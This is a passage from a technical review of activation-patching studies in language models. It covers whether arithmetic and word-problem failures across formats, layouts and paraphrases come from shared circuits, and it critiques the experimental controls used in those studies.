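Kim and colleagues interpret the repairs as evidence of an underweighted circuit. But they also found that the shared heads' outputs were as large on failed questions as on solved ones, to within about 1%, so the signal was not weak in absolute terms. It may have pointed partly in the wrong direction, as in the Anna Faris example, or a competing signal may have outweighed it until it was doubled.

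## Copying activations from a solved format into a failed one

Copying activations from a run that solved the same problem can repair a circuit that was too weak and, unlike amplification, one that received the wrong number. Naganna and colleagues tried this with the late arithmetic neurons that symbols, code and word problems share.

### The transfer experiment

1. Choose an operator, a donor format and a target format. Find up to 600 pairs of operands that the model gets right in the donor format and wrong in the target format.
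2. Run the donor prompt and save the activations of the shared neurons at the final position.
3. Run the failed prompt with the same operands, but overwrite the shared neurons at its final position with the saved values. Change nothing else.
4. Count how often the model now gives the right answer.

A neuron counts as shared if it ranks among the top *k* in its layer in all three formats. With *k* = 50, the copy covers at most 800 of the 229,376 MLP neurons in layers 16 to 31 of Llama-3-8B. These are the shares of failed problems that it repaired:

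| Operator | Donor: code | Donor: word problem |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Above 97% | Above 97% |
| Subtraction | Above 97% | Above 97% |
| Multiplication | 80–85% | 80–85% |
| Division | Variable, and lower for large *k* | About 90% |

Copying activations from the same number of randomly chosen neurons repaired almost nothing. Two smaller Llama models showed the same general pattern. For division with code as the donor format, Naganna and colleagues suggest that larger sets of neurons include some with code-specific activation patterns, which interfere with the answer. They also advise caution about division because its answers repeat often.

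In both columns, activations were copied into the plain-symbol format, so the experiment repairs a model that fails `44 + 22 =` but solves the same sum as code or a story. This is the reverse of the case where a model solves a problem in digits and fails it in words. For multiplication, the only operator with accuracy figures, Llama-3-8B missed 621 problems in symbols and 78 in code, so at least 543 of the problems it missed in symbols had a correct code version to copy activations from. It also missed 875 word problems, for which there is no reported recovery rate.

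Naganna and colleagues conclude that failures across formats come mostly from different activation states of a shared circuit rather than from distinct circuits. The recovery rates are impressive, but they don't establish that conclusion.

### One failed sum with two possible causes

Suppose a model answers 66 to `print(44 + 22)` and 64 to `44 + 22 =`. This could happen in at least two ways:

- **Shared addition, wrong number.** Both formats use the same neurons to add. In symbols, an attention head delivers 20 instead of 22, and the neurons correctly add 44 and 20.
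- **Separate addition, one faulty.** Each format has its own neurons for adding. Both sets receive 44 and 22, but the set for symbols produces 64.

In either case, the sum then reaches late neurons that both formats share, and these turn it into logits. Here are three invented neurons of this kind:

| Late neuron promotes | Code run | Failed symbols run | Symbols run after the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
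| Numbers ending in 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Numbers ending in 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Numbers from 60 to 69 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total for 66** | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| **Total for 64** | 2 | 5 | 2 |

The late neurons have the same activations under either cause, so the copy makes the model answer 66 in both cases. The recovery rate would therefore rise just as much whether the cause is a wrong number in a shared circuit, which fits Naganna and colleagues' conclusion, or a faulty set of neurons for symbols, which contradicts it.

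Linear probes could read the answer from the residual stream by layer 19, and 12 of the 16 patched layers come after that. The donor always has the same operands as the target, so they have the same correct answer. In those 12 layers, the copied activations may simply contain the answer, 66.

The way Naganna and colleagues chose the neurons adds to the problem. They ranked neurons by the effect of patching in another problem's activations, which favours neurons that can carry an answer from one run to another. The transfer experiment requires the same ability, so random neurons, which weren't selected for it, are a weak comparison. A harder test would copy activations from an equal number of top-ranked neurons that matter in code but not in the other formats. If these repaired the symbols run about as well, the repair wouldn't depend on the neurons being shared.

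The earlier ablation experiment also cannot establish whether the formats share one circuit. Removing the shared neurons harmed performance on all three formats, but it would do so even if the formats shared only the late neurons that produce the output.

The transfer rules out one kind of separate circuit. If symbols had their own late neurons that strongly promoted the answer 64, copying the shared neurons' activations would leave their effect in place, and the model would often still answer 64. This rarely happened for addition or subtraction, so the path from the shared neurons to the output seems to work in the failed runs, even with activations from another format. The 15–20% of multiplication failures that remained may involve competing neurons, or the shared neurons may carry only part of the product.

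### Why a late copy can hide an earlier fault

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the general problem using a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the logit of "Prize".

Suppose we now run the model on two random words and copy in activations from the "Nobel Peace" run, one component at a time. Copying the head's output has no effect, because the neuron still isn't receiving "Peace". Copying the neuron's activation alone restores "Prize". The neuron was active in the donor run only because the head had already supplied "Nobel", so the copied value includes the head's contribution. An experimenter who saw only this result might overlook the head.

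Heimersheim and Nanda call copying activations from a working run into a failing one "denoising", and copying them in the opposite direction "noising". In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both words, while denoising one component at a time identifies only the neuron. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that a successful patch shows one sufficient way to control the output, and that other pathways may also be sufficient.

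Reversing the copy would not be enough to explain the failed sum, though, because copying the late neurons from the failed symbols run into the code run would change the code run's answer from 66 to 64 under either cause. The stage at which activations are copied matters more here than the direction.

A recovery rate also doesn't show how close the model already was to the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that yes-or-no measures can make one component seem solely responsible because it happens to push the model over the threshold. If 66 was already a close second to 64, a small push would correct the answer. The near-zero result for random neurons shows that not just any disturbance is enough, but not how large a push the failed problems needed.

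### An earlier repair using a shared circuit

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, had already improved GPT-2 Medium's performance on one task by adjusting parts of a circuit that works in another. The model always preferred the right name in their version of the John-and-Mary task. The task it often failed lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. The model always named one of the three colours, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

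Of the 32 attention heads in either circuit, 25 were in both, an overlap of 0.78. The main difference concerned four heads that help the model reject the wrong name:

- Three inhibition heads make later heads pay less attention to the repeated name. On the colour task they were active, but spread their attention over all the colours instead of favouring the wrong ones.
- A negative mover head lowers the logit of whichever word it attends to. On the colour task it attended mostly to the first token of the prompt, which often means that a head is doing nothing.

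Merullo and colleagues forced all four heads to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Adjusting only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and adjusting only the negative mover head, to 78.1%.

Like the arithmetic transfer, this repair supplies information the model was missing. Knowing which two of the three colours are wrong is enough to identify the right one. The result for the negative mover head is unsurprising, since lowering the logits of both wrong colours directly favours the right one.

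The inhibition heads provide better evidence because they work mainly through other heads. From the name task, Merullo and colleagues predicted that the later heads, which copy a word into the answer, would attend less to the wrong colours. Their attention to those colours fell by an average of 8.7%, and their contributions to the logits roughly tripled. The two parts of the circuit therefore interact in much the same way in both tasks. (The researchers measured these changes only on examples that the model had solved before the repair, to keep the comparison fair.)

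They speculate that information about which object the question concerns reaches the final position too late for the inhibition heads to use it. If so, the shared components would be failing because they lack the right input. However, the two tasks are different problems, not two formats of one problem, so the experiment is more a precedent for the method than evidence about format sensitivity.

### Controls that would separate the causes

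The two explanations of the failed sum differ only in what happens before the model produces a sum. A more informative experiment would therefore supply an input to the addition and leave the sum to be computed in the failed run. The table shows what each copy into `44 + 22 =` should produce if it works as intended.

| What is copied from a code run | Shared addition received 20 | Symbols have their own faulty addition |
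|---|---|---|
| Late neurons, from 44 + 22 | 66 | 66 |
| Late neurons, from 70 − 4 | 66 | 66 |
| Late neurons, from 13 + 40 | 53 | 53 |
| Only the second number, from 13 + 22 | 66 | 64 |

Copying only the second number distinguishes between the two causes. The donor's answer is 35, so if the target run now answers 66, that answer wasn't copied from the donor. The target run must have added 44 and 22. This would show that the failure came from a wrong input, but a separate, working set of neurons for symbols could still have done the adding. Ablating the neurons that add in code would test whether the symbols run depends on them too.

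#### Copying one number or the operation

Copying activations can transfer one part of a problem without the rest. Cheng and colleagues moved an operation from one story to another without its numbers, and Feucht and colleagues moved single inputs between problems in Llama-3.1-8B. When they copied the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April", the model answered December, which is two months after October.

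Their method finds a small number of directions in the residual stream that carry the chosen input, and swaps only the values along those directions:

*h*<sub>new</sub> = *h*<sub>target</sub> + *R*(*R*<sup>T</sup>*h*<sub>donor</sub> − *R*<sup>T</sup>*h*<sub>target</sub>)

The columns of *R* are the directions, eight for months and 16 for sums, in a 4,096-dimensional space. The method learns them from examples of what the model should answer after the swap. For months, weekdays and hours, the swap worked more than 95% of the time immediately before the MLP block in layer 18. Immediately after that block, success for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, because the model had begun to turn the inputs into an answer. Plain sums were harder to separate, and the swap worked about 60% of the time at that stage.

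The useful range for copying in Llama-3.1-8B is therefore between layer 15, where one of the inputs reaches the final position, and the MLP block in layer 18. If Llama-3-8B is similar, Naganna and colleagues could first repeat their transfer with only the shared neurons in layers 16 and 17. High recovery would show that the repair doesn't require copying a finished answer, but low recovery would be harder to interpret because the failure might be in attention, which the copy doesn't change.

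Even an early copy can transfer too much. Replacing the whole residual stream at the final position might also bring over whatever signal activates the neurons for code. The model could then add correctly with those neurons, without using the faulty ones for symbols. Copying one number at a time reduces this risk.

Even then, the copy might fail only because code and symbols represent 22 differently. Researchers could check this with problems the model solves in both formats. If swapping the second number changes the answer as expected on those problems, the same swap should also work on failed problems where the addition is intact.

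Copying an activation can change the answer through a route that the model wasn't using. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that this can happen when the copied direction combines two unrelated directions. One differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output, while the other affects the output but doesn't normally carry the concept. Swapping values along the combined direction changes the answer, so that direction seems to carry the concept. Learning directions on some formats and testing them on others would give more convincing evidence, because a misleading combination is less likely to work across all of them.

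#### Donors with other operands or the same answer

Naganna and colleagues planned a control using a donor with different operands, but in their text and figure captions they report results only for matched donors and random neurons. If activations from 13 + 40 made the model answer 44 + 22 correctly, that would be strong evidence that the shared circuit had been too weakly active. If the model answered 53 instead, that would mean the neurons carry the donor's answer. Recovery would be low both in that case and if the copied activations had no effect, so the experimenters would also need to count how often the model gives the donor's answer.

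*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) uses a similar control to study written reasoning. It copies the activations of selected attention heads from a run that reasons about one question into a run that answers another question without reasoning. Any improvement must come partly from something other than the first question's content.

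A donor such as 70 − 4 has the same answer as 44 + 22 but a different operation and different operands. If it repairs 44 + 22 as well as the matched donor does, the late neurons carry the answer regardless of how the model obtained it.

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, shows how misleading a transfer can be without such controls. One attention head in Qwen2.5-7B seemed to have a clear role in calculating with clock times. Ablating a set of five heads, led by this one, hurt performance on those problems much more than on others, and the selected heads contained decodable information about the task. Restoring the head's own activation at the prompt's positions repaired 82% of the damage from ablating that head.

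Quirke then copied the head's activation from a prompt that adds times (the donor) into one that subtracts them. This raised the log-probability of the donor's answer by 1.209. The increase was 1.338 when the donor was also a subtraction prompt, so the head was carrying something general about the prompt rather than the operation.

None of the eight heads or sets of heads that had passed a similar repair test carried a computation cleanly into another prompt. Quirke cautions that such a signal could still exist, since the method may miss some kinds. In one check, adding a known function vector raised success from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. The study tested only attention heads, so it doesn't refute the results for MLP neurons, but it does show why random components are not a sufficient control.

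#### Starting from the failed runs

Naganna and colleagues chose their neurons using solved problems, so they don't know which neurons produced the wrong answers. Scoring neurons by how much they favour the model's own answer, as de Varda and colleagues do, would help identify them. If the neurons that produced the wrong answer 64 were largely shared between formats, this would support a shared circuit in a bad activation state, whereas a separate or competing circuit would be more likely if they were mostly specific to symbols. The search should include the layers before the answer appears, because neurons that only output 64 could be shared under either explanation.

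Independent evidence suggests that models share addition neurons across at least some formats. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that help add ordinary numbers, and subsets of them also help add months, weekdays and hours. Ablating all 28 lowered accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while ablating all the neurons in that MLP block except these 28 left accuracy at 86%. This makes it less plausible that symbols and code use separate addition neurons, although the study didn't test code.

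They also copied activations out of failed runs to find where the failures occurred. The model sometimes gives the wrong month for "twenty months after October", where it should add 20 and 10 and convert 30 to June. They took the part of the residual stream that carries the sum and copied it into an ordinary addition prompt, so that the model could give the sum as a number. For month problems the model had answered wrongly, this produced the correct sum in 63% of interventions. In these cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month. It may also have added correctly in some of the other 37%, because copying produced the expected number in only a little over 60% of examples overall.

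The same method could diagnose a failed `44 + 22 =`. Researchers would copy the activations that encode its sum, just after layer 18, into a code prompt for a different problem. If the code run then produced 66, the symbols run had added correctly and the error occurred in a later layer. If it produced 64, the error occurred during the addition or before it, and copying the activations for each of the two numbers separately would show which.

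## Failures set off by layout and paraphrase

A model can also fail when only a problem's layout or wording changes and the digits and required calculation stay the same. In one case, a Llama model wrongly ranks 9.11 above 9.8 when the prompt uses a question-and-answer layout. In another, models solve a grade-school word problem but fail it after researchers change the characters' names or write "$5" as "5 dollars".

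### 9.8 and 9.11 in three layouts

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" in three layouts.

| Layout | What surrounds the question | Wrong answers in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "Answer:" after it | 0% |
| Question-and-answer | "Q:" before it, "A:" after it | 100% |
| Chat | Markers that open the user's and the model's turns | 95% |

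Sandoval then copied activations from the plain run into the question-and-answer run. Copying a layer's whole output never worked, and usually made the model produce gibberish such as repeated "://". Copying only the attention heads' output, and letting the MLP block process it as usual, worked every time at layer 10 but not at layer 9 or 11. Copying layer 10's attention output in the other direction, from the question-and-answer run into the plain run, made the model answer 9.11.

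Misaligned tokens may be a simpler explanation for the gibberish than Sandoval's, which is that the two layouts represent the question in incompatible ways. The "Q:" shifts every later token, and Sandoval copied activations position by position from the start of the prompt, so activations for one word overwrote those for another. The same misalignment makes the successful repair harder to interpret. The paper also describes that repair sometimes as copying the heads' outputs and sometimes as copying their attention weights, which are different interventions.

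Under the logit lens, the two runs appeared to diverge at layer 25. The top token was "9" in the plain layout and "both" in the question-and-answer layout, with "9" at 0.3% probability in the latter. But 9.8 and 9.11 both begin with "9", so this can't show which number the model was more likely to give.

### The same features at different strengths

Sandoval argues that the layouts change the strength of shared features rather than activating separate circuits. The evidence comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary (32,768 here). For each layout, Sandoval listed the 20 most active features at several layers and counted how many appeared on both lists.

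| Layer | Features on both lists | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 16 | 0.67 |
| 13 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 12 | 0.43 |
| 31 | 16 | 0.67 |

Among the shared features, two were about 1.5 and 1.6 times as active in the question-and-answer layout, and a layer-29 feature that Sandoval associates with correct reasoning was about a third as active.

One circuit in two activation states would produce this result, but the evidence is correlational because Sandoval didn't change individual features to see whether the answer changed. Sandoval describes the two amplified features as detectors of the question-and-answer layout in one place and as number-processing features in another. If they detect the layout, we would expect them to be more active in it. Both prompts also contain the same question, so the prompts would share many features even if separate circuits did the comparison. A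 useful baseline would be the feature overlap between two different questions in the same layout.

### How far the decimal result can be trusted

At temperature zero, a model always picks its most likely next token, so running the same prompt 1,000 times mostly repeats one observation. The chat layout's 95% failure rate is therefore hard to explain. For other models, Sandoval reports error rates such as 25% and 85% from ten runs each, which ten runs can't produce. An appendix also lists the question-and-answer prompt as the one that works.

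The repair has been shown to work on only one pair of numbers. Sandoval tried five pairs, and in each the smaller number looks bigger if the digits after the decimal point are read as a whole number, such as 11 against 8. The model got three pairs right in both layouts. In the question-and-answer layout it failed on 9.8 and 9.11 and on 10.9 and 10.11, and the repair didn't work on 10.9 and 10.11.

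Both failed pairs contain ".11", so the model may have trouble with particular numbers rather than with comparing decimals in general. Sandoval describes earlier work that used Monitor, a tool for inspecting neurons, and found that neurons related to the September 11 attacks and to Bible verses were active on this question. Suppressing those concepts cut the error rate by 21%. 9.11 does come after 9.8 when both are read as dates or verse numbers, so the layout might strengthen a competing association while the comparison circuit works normally.

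Sandoval makes the boldest claim, reporting that any eight of layer 10's 16 even-numbered attention heads repair the answer, that seven never do, and that odd-numbered heads never help. This would be very surprising, because the layer adds up the outputs of all its heads, so renumbering them would leave the model unchanged. The paper also contradicts itself, since one figure shows each even head succeeding alone while a table gives single heads a success rate of 0%.

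The reported amount of testing is implausible too. Testing every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads 50 times each would take about 6.5 million runs. Sandoval reports four to five hours of total computing time, running one prompt at a time, which would require more than 360 runs a second on an 8-billion-parameter model.

NYU Tandon, Sandoval's university, repeats the claim without new evidence in a notice titled *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads*, and no direct replication or rebuttal seems to have appeared. The closest check is *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), which used prompts such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the ten heads with the largest patching effects were five even-numbered and five odd-numbered heads, none of them in layer 10. In Qwen2.5-3B,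 the two strongest were heads 5 and 7 in layer 24. These results count against a general rule that even-numbered heads compare numbers, but they don't rule out Sandoval's result for 9.8 and 9.11, because the study used whole numbers and an earlier version of Llama.

A better test of the repair would use many pairs of decimals, align the tokens, and copy from a plain run about different numbers. Suppose the bigger number came second in the plain run and first in the repaired run. If the repaired run then gave its second number, the copy would have carried over the plain run's answer. If it gave its bigger number, the copy would have restored something needed for the comparison.

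### What else a question-and-answer layout can change

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) provide firmer evidence, in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, that layout can affect which of two competing mechanisms prevails. They gave GPT-2 small a false statement, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google", followed by either the start of the same sentence or a question about who developed the iPhone. The model gave the true answer 5% of the time when completing the sentence and 50% when answering the question. Repeating the sentence encourages copying, which competes with recalling the fact.

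They then strengthened two heads' attention to the false answer, which these heads suppress, in both layouts. Among answers that were either the true company or the false one, the share of true ones rose to 46% for sentences and 94% for questions. The same heads therefore affect the outcome in both layouts, as one would expect from a shared mechanism. But the intervention was crude, because it also made GPT-2 give neither answer to over 1,300 of the 4,329 questions. Llama 3.1 8B was less sensitive to the layout, and the researchers found no comparably specialized heads in it.

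A model can also represent which of two numbers is bigger and still answer wrongly. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) used a question-and-answer layout to ask models to compare numbers in mixed notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 55% correctly, where guessing gives 50%, but a linear probe recovered the correct ranking from its activations 95% of the time. The probe shows that the information is available, but not that the model normally uses it.

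### Changing names and number formats

A paraphrase has more chances to cause an error when a word problem takes several steps. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) rewrote 677 GSM8K problems, swapping the characters' names in 341 and changing how the numbers were written in 336, for example from "60%" to "60 percent". They counted a flip when a model solved the original but failed the rewritten version.

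| Model | All problems | Names swapped | Numbers rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

These rates are surprisingly high for such small changes. They appear to be shares of all the problems, including those a model failed in the original wording. If so, Mistral must have solved at least 63.1% of the originals in the number set. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (Labiosa, Buff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mistral-7B solved only 59.6% of GSM8K problems. Unless Han and colleagues' problems were unusually easy, Mistral would have had to lose nearly every correct answer when "$5" became "5 dollars". Errors in how the answers were read might explain some of this. In one of their experiments, Labiosa and colleagues found that cutting off written solutions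 too early had made a 3.5-point loss look like a 7.3-point gain.

The flip rate also counts only answers that change from right to wrong. Rewording can turn wrong answers into right ones too, so a flip rate of 45.1% doesn't mean that accuracy fell by 45.1 points.

### Following the difference through the layers

Han and colleagues used the logit lens to find where the original and rewritten runs diverge. At each layer it gives two sets of token probabilities, *p* for the original and *q* for the rewritten problem. The first divergence layer is the earliest one where the top tokens differ. To measure the size of the difference, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

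Δ = ½ Σ *p* log(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log(*q*/*m*), where *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2

Δ is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The Cascading Amplification Index is the share of layers after the first divergence layer at which Δ rises, regardless of the size of the rise. If Δ is 0.10 at the first divergence layer and then 0.15, 0.12, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.28, it rises in three of five steps, so the index is 0.6.

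| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First divergence layer, flipped problems | 9.1 | 13.0 | 17.2 |
| First divergence layer, other problems | 11.6 | 14.7 | 19.5 |
| Amplification index, flipped problems | 0.616 | 0.548 | 0.500 |
| Amplification index, stable problems | 0.545 | 0.511 | 0.472 |
| Chance that the index ranks a flipped problem above a stable one | 0.679 | 0.593 | 0.560 |

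Flipped problems diverge earlier, and the difference grows at more layers. In Mistral, Δ was about 1.7 times as large for flipped problems as for stable ones at layer 4, and 9.9 times as large at the final layer. Some of that growth is inevitable, because Han and colleagues focus on the position where the model writes its answer, and a flipped problem has a different answer by definition. The index also predicts flips only weakly, as the last row shows, where guessing would give 0.5.

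A model's initial confidence seems to matter more. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, studied reworded multiple-choice questions in Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B, which answered in one pass without written reasoning. They predicted failures from three numbers:

- the right answer's lead over its closest rival on the original question
- the size of the change in the residual stream where a chosen range of layers begins
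- how much that change grows across those layers

The combination ranked a failure above a success 95.3% of the time in Qwen and 91.0% in Gemma. The lead alone did so 86.9% of the time in Qwen. Many rewordings may therefore cause failures because the original answer was nearly tied with another.

### How many failures a repair recovers

Han and colleagues copied activations from the original run into the rewritten run for 60 flipped problems per model, one layer at a time, at the token positions that differed. They also tried two repairs on larger sets: steering, which adds the average difference between original and rewritten runs to the activations, and retraining a few layers.

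| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying activations | 71.7% (43 of 60) | 5.0% (3 of 60) | 0% (0 of 60) |
| Steering | 12.2% | 5.2% | 7.2% |
| Retraining selected layers | 11.3% | 4.9% | 7.2% |
| Type of failure | Localized | Distributed | Entangled |

Directly editing Qwen's MLP weights made the results slightly worse. The labels follow fixed rules. Failures are labeled localized if copying repairs more than half of them. If copying repairs less than a tenth, they are labeled distributed when ablating attention repairs more failures than ablating MLP blocks, and entangled when ablating MLP blocks repairs more.

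Only small differences separate distributed from entangled. Ablating a single attention block repaired 27 of Mistral's 60 failures, and ablating a single MLP block repaired 21. For Qwen, the numbers were 24 and 29. The repairs also fit the labels poorly, because changing one layer was enough to fix those failures. The high success rate may partly come from trying every layer in turn on answers that were nearly tied. Han and colleagues don't report a random control or how often the same ablations make the model fail problems it had solved.

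The failure to repair Qwen by copying is also suspicious because restoring the original activations at every changed token in the first layer gives the model almost the original problem, which it should usually solve. A recovery rate of zero suggests that the copy didn't restore the problem properly. Writing "$5" as "5 dollars" can change the number and order of tokens, which makes it hard to match positions.

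Labiosa and colleagues checked for this problem by copying activations at all layers at once, which should repair nearly every failure. Their prompts contained typos, scanning errors and similar noise. The full copy repaired 90% of failures in Llama-3-8B, but only 67% in Qwen2.5-7B and at most 65% in Mistral-7B. Some of the difference between Llama and the others may therefore come from the patching method. In the larger Qwen2.5-14B, the full copy repaired 85%, and copying at single early layers repaired 73.1%, compared with 20.5% for a random patch. So a change at one layer can sometimes repair failures in the Qwen family.

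In Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5, the two models with the most reliable patching, Labiosa and colleagues found that copying activations from the successful run into the failed one worked best at early layers. Within each model, copying tended to repair fewer failures at the layers where the two runs differed more. A successful early copy doesn't locate the fault, because it largely undoes the rewording before the rest of the model runs.

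In Llama, copying the activations of the same problem repaired 72% of failures, while adding an average difference, which mostly keeps what the problems have in common, repaired 12%. This suggests that only a small part of the failures happen because "5 dollars" weakens the same general signal in every problem, though adding an average difference may have been too crude to restore that signal.

### One step or many

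Naganna and colleagues copied the activations of shared neurons at the final position in single-step arithmetic, where the model calculates the answer in one pass, so the copied activations can contain the result. A GSM8K problem can take hundreds of passes, because the model writes out its solution token by token. If it writes a wrong number in the second step, later steps can use that number correctly and still reach a wrong answer. The activations at the final answer then differ because the preceding text differs, even if every arithmetic component works. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the rewording may take effect at earlier steps than the ones they measured.

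A change that repairs an answer may explain only part of the difference between two runs. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, studied a model whose answer changed from "yes" to "no" when they reworded a question about an X-ray. Changing one feature restored the "yes" but reversed only 28% of the shift between the two answers.

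*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examined cases where models wrote the wrong sign while calculating determinants. Ablating all the attention heads in one late layer of Qwen corrected none of these errors. The best single head had under 7% of the effect of a group of MLP blocks. Correcting failures like these may require changing several components at once, which tests of one head or layer can miss.

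### Whether a shared circuit can fail across many layers

A failure that shows up in many layers can still come from one shared circuit. A small change at the start of the prompt affects the input to every later layer, so the activations of a single circuit would also differ at many layers. But this explanation is only useful if researchers can identify the circuit as a specific part of the model, since any two prompts share the model as a whole. Han and colleagues didn't test whether the original and rewritten problems depend on the same components, so their three types of failure don't distinguish one shared circuit from separate ones.

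Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, studied GSM8K-style problems that Llama-3.3-70B failed after they added an irrelevant clause. For comparison, they wrote a harmless clause with the same numbers. Copying the question's activations from the harmless version into the failed one restored the right answer almost fully up to layer 22, but hardly at all by layer 36. Between those layers, the model seems to determine which operations the problem requires.

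They then selected attention heads in layers 23 to 36 by whether they pushed the model towards or away from using the irrelevant clause. Doubling the output of the 134 heads that pushed away from it repaired 51% of the failures, compared with 19% for random heads from other layers. On problems without the clause that the model normally solved, ablating the same 134 heads cut accuracy to 47%, while ablating random heads left it at 98%. Heads that matter for ordinary problems are therefore also involved in the failures. This fits a shared circuit that a competing signal outweighs, but the two groups of heads don't simply oppose each other, because doubling the heads that pushed towards the clause also repaired 33% of the failures.

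A paraphrase may not reliably put the model in a state where it fails. Hu and colleagues tested reworded questions with the answer choices in four different orders, and 32 rewordings caused Qwen3-32B to fail in at least one order. Of these, 28 caused a failure in only one order, and none did in all four. Copying one late attention output from the original question, with the choices in the same order, repaired 16 of 37 failures. Copying it from other questions with the same correct letter worked in only 10 of 148 attempts, so the repair depended on more than the letter of the answer.
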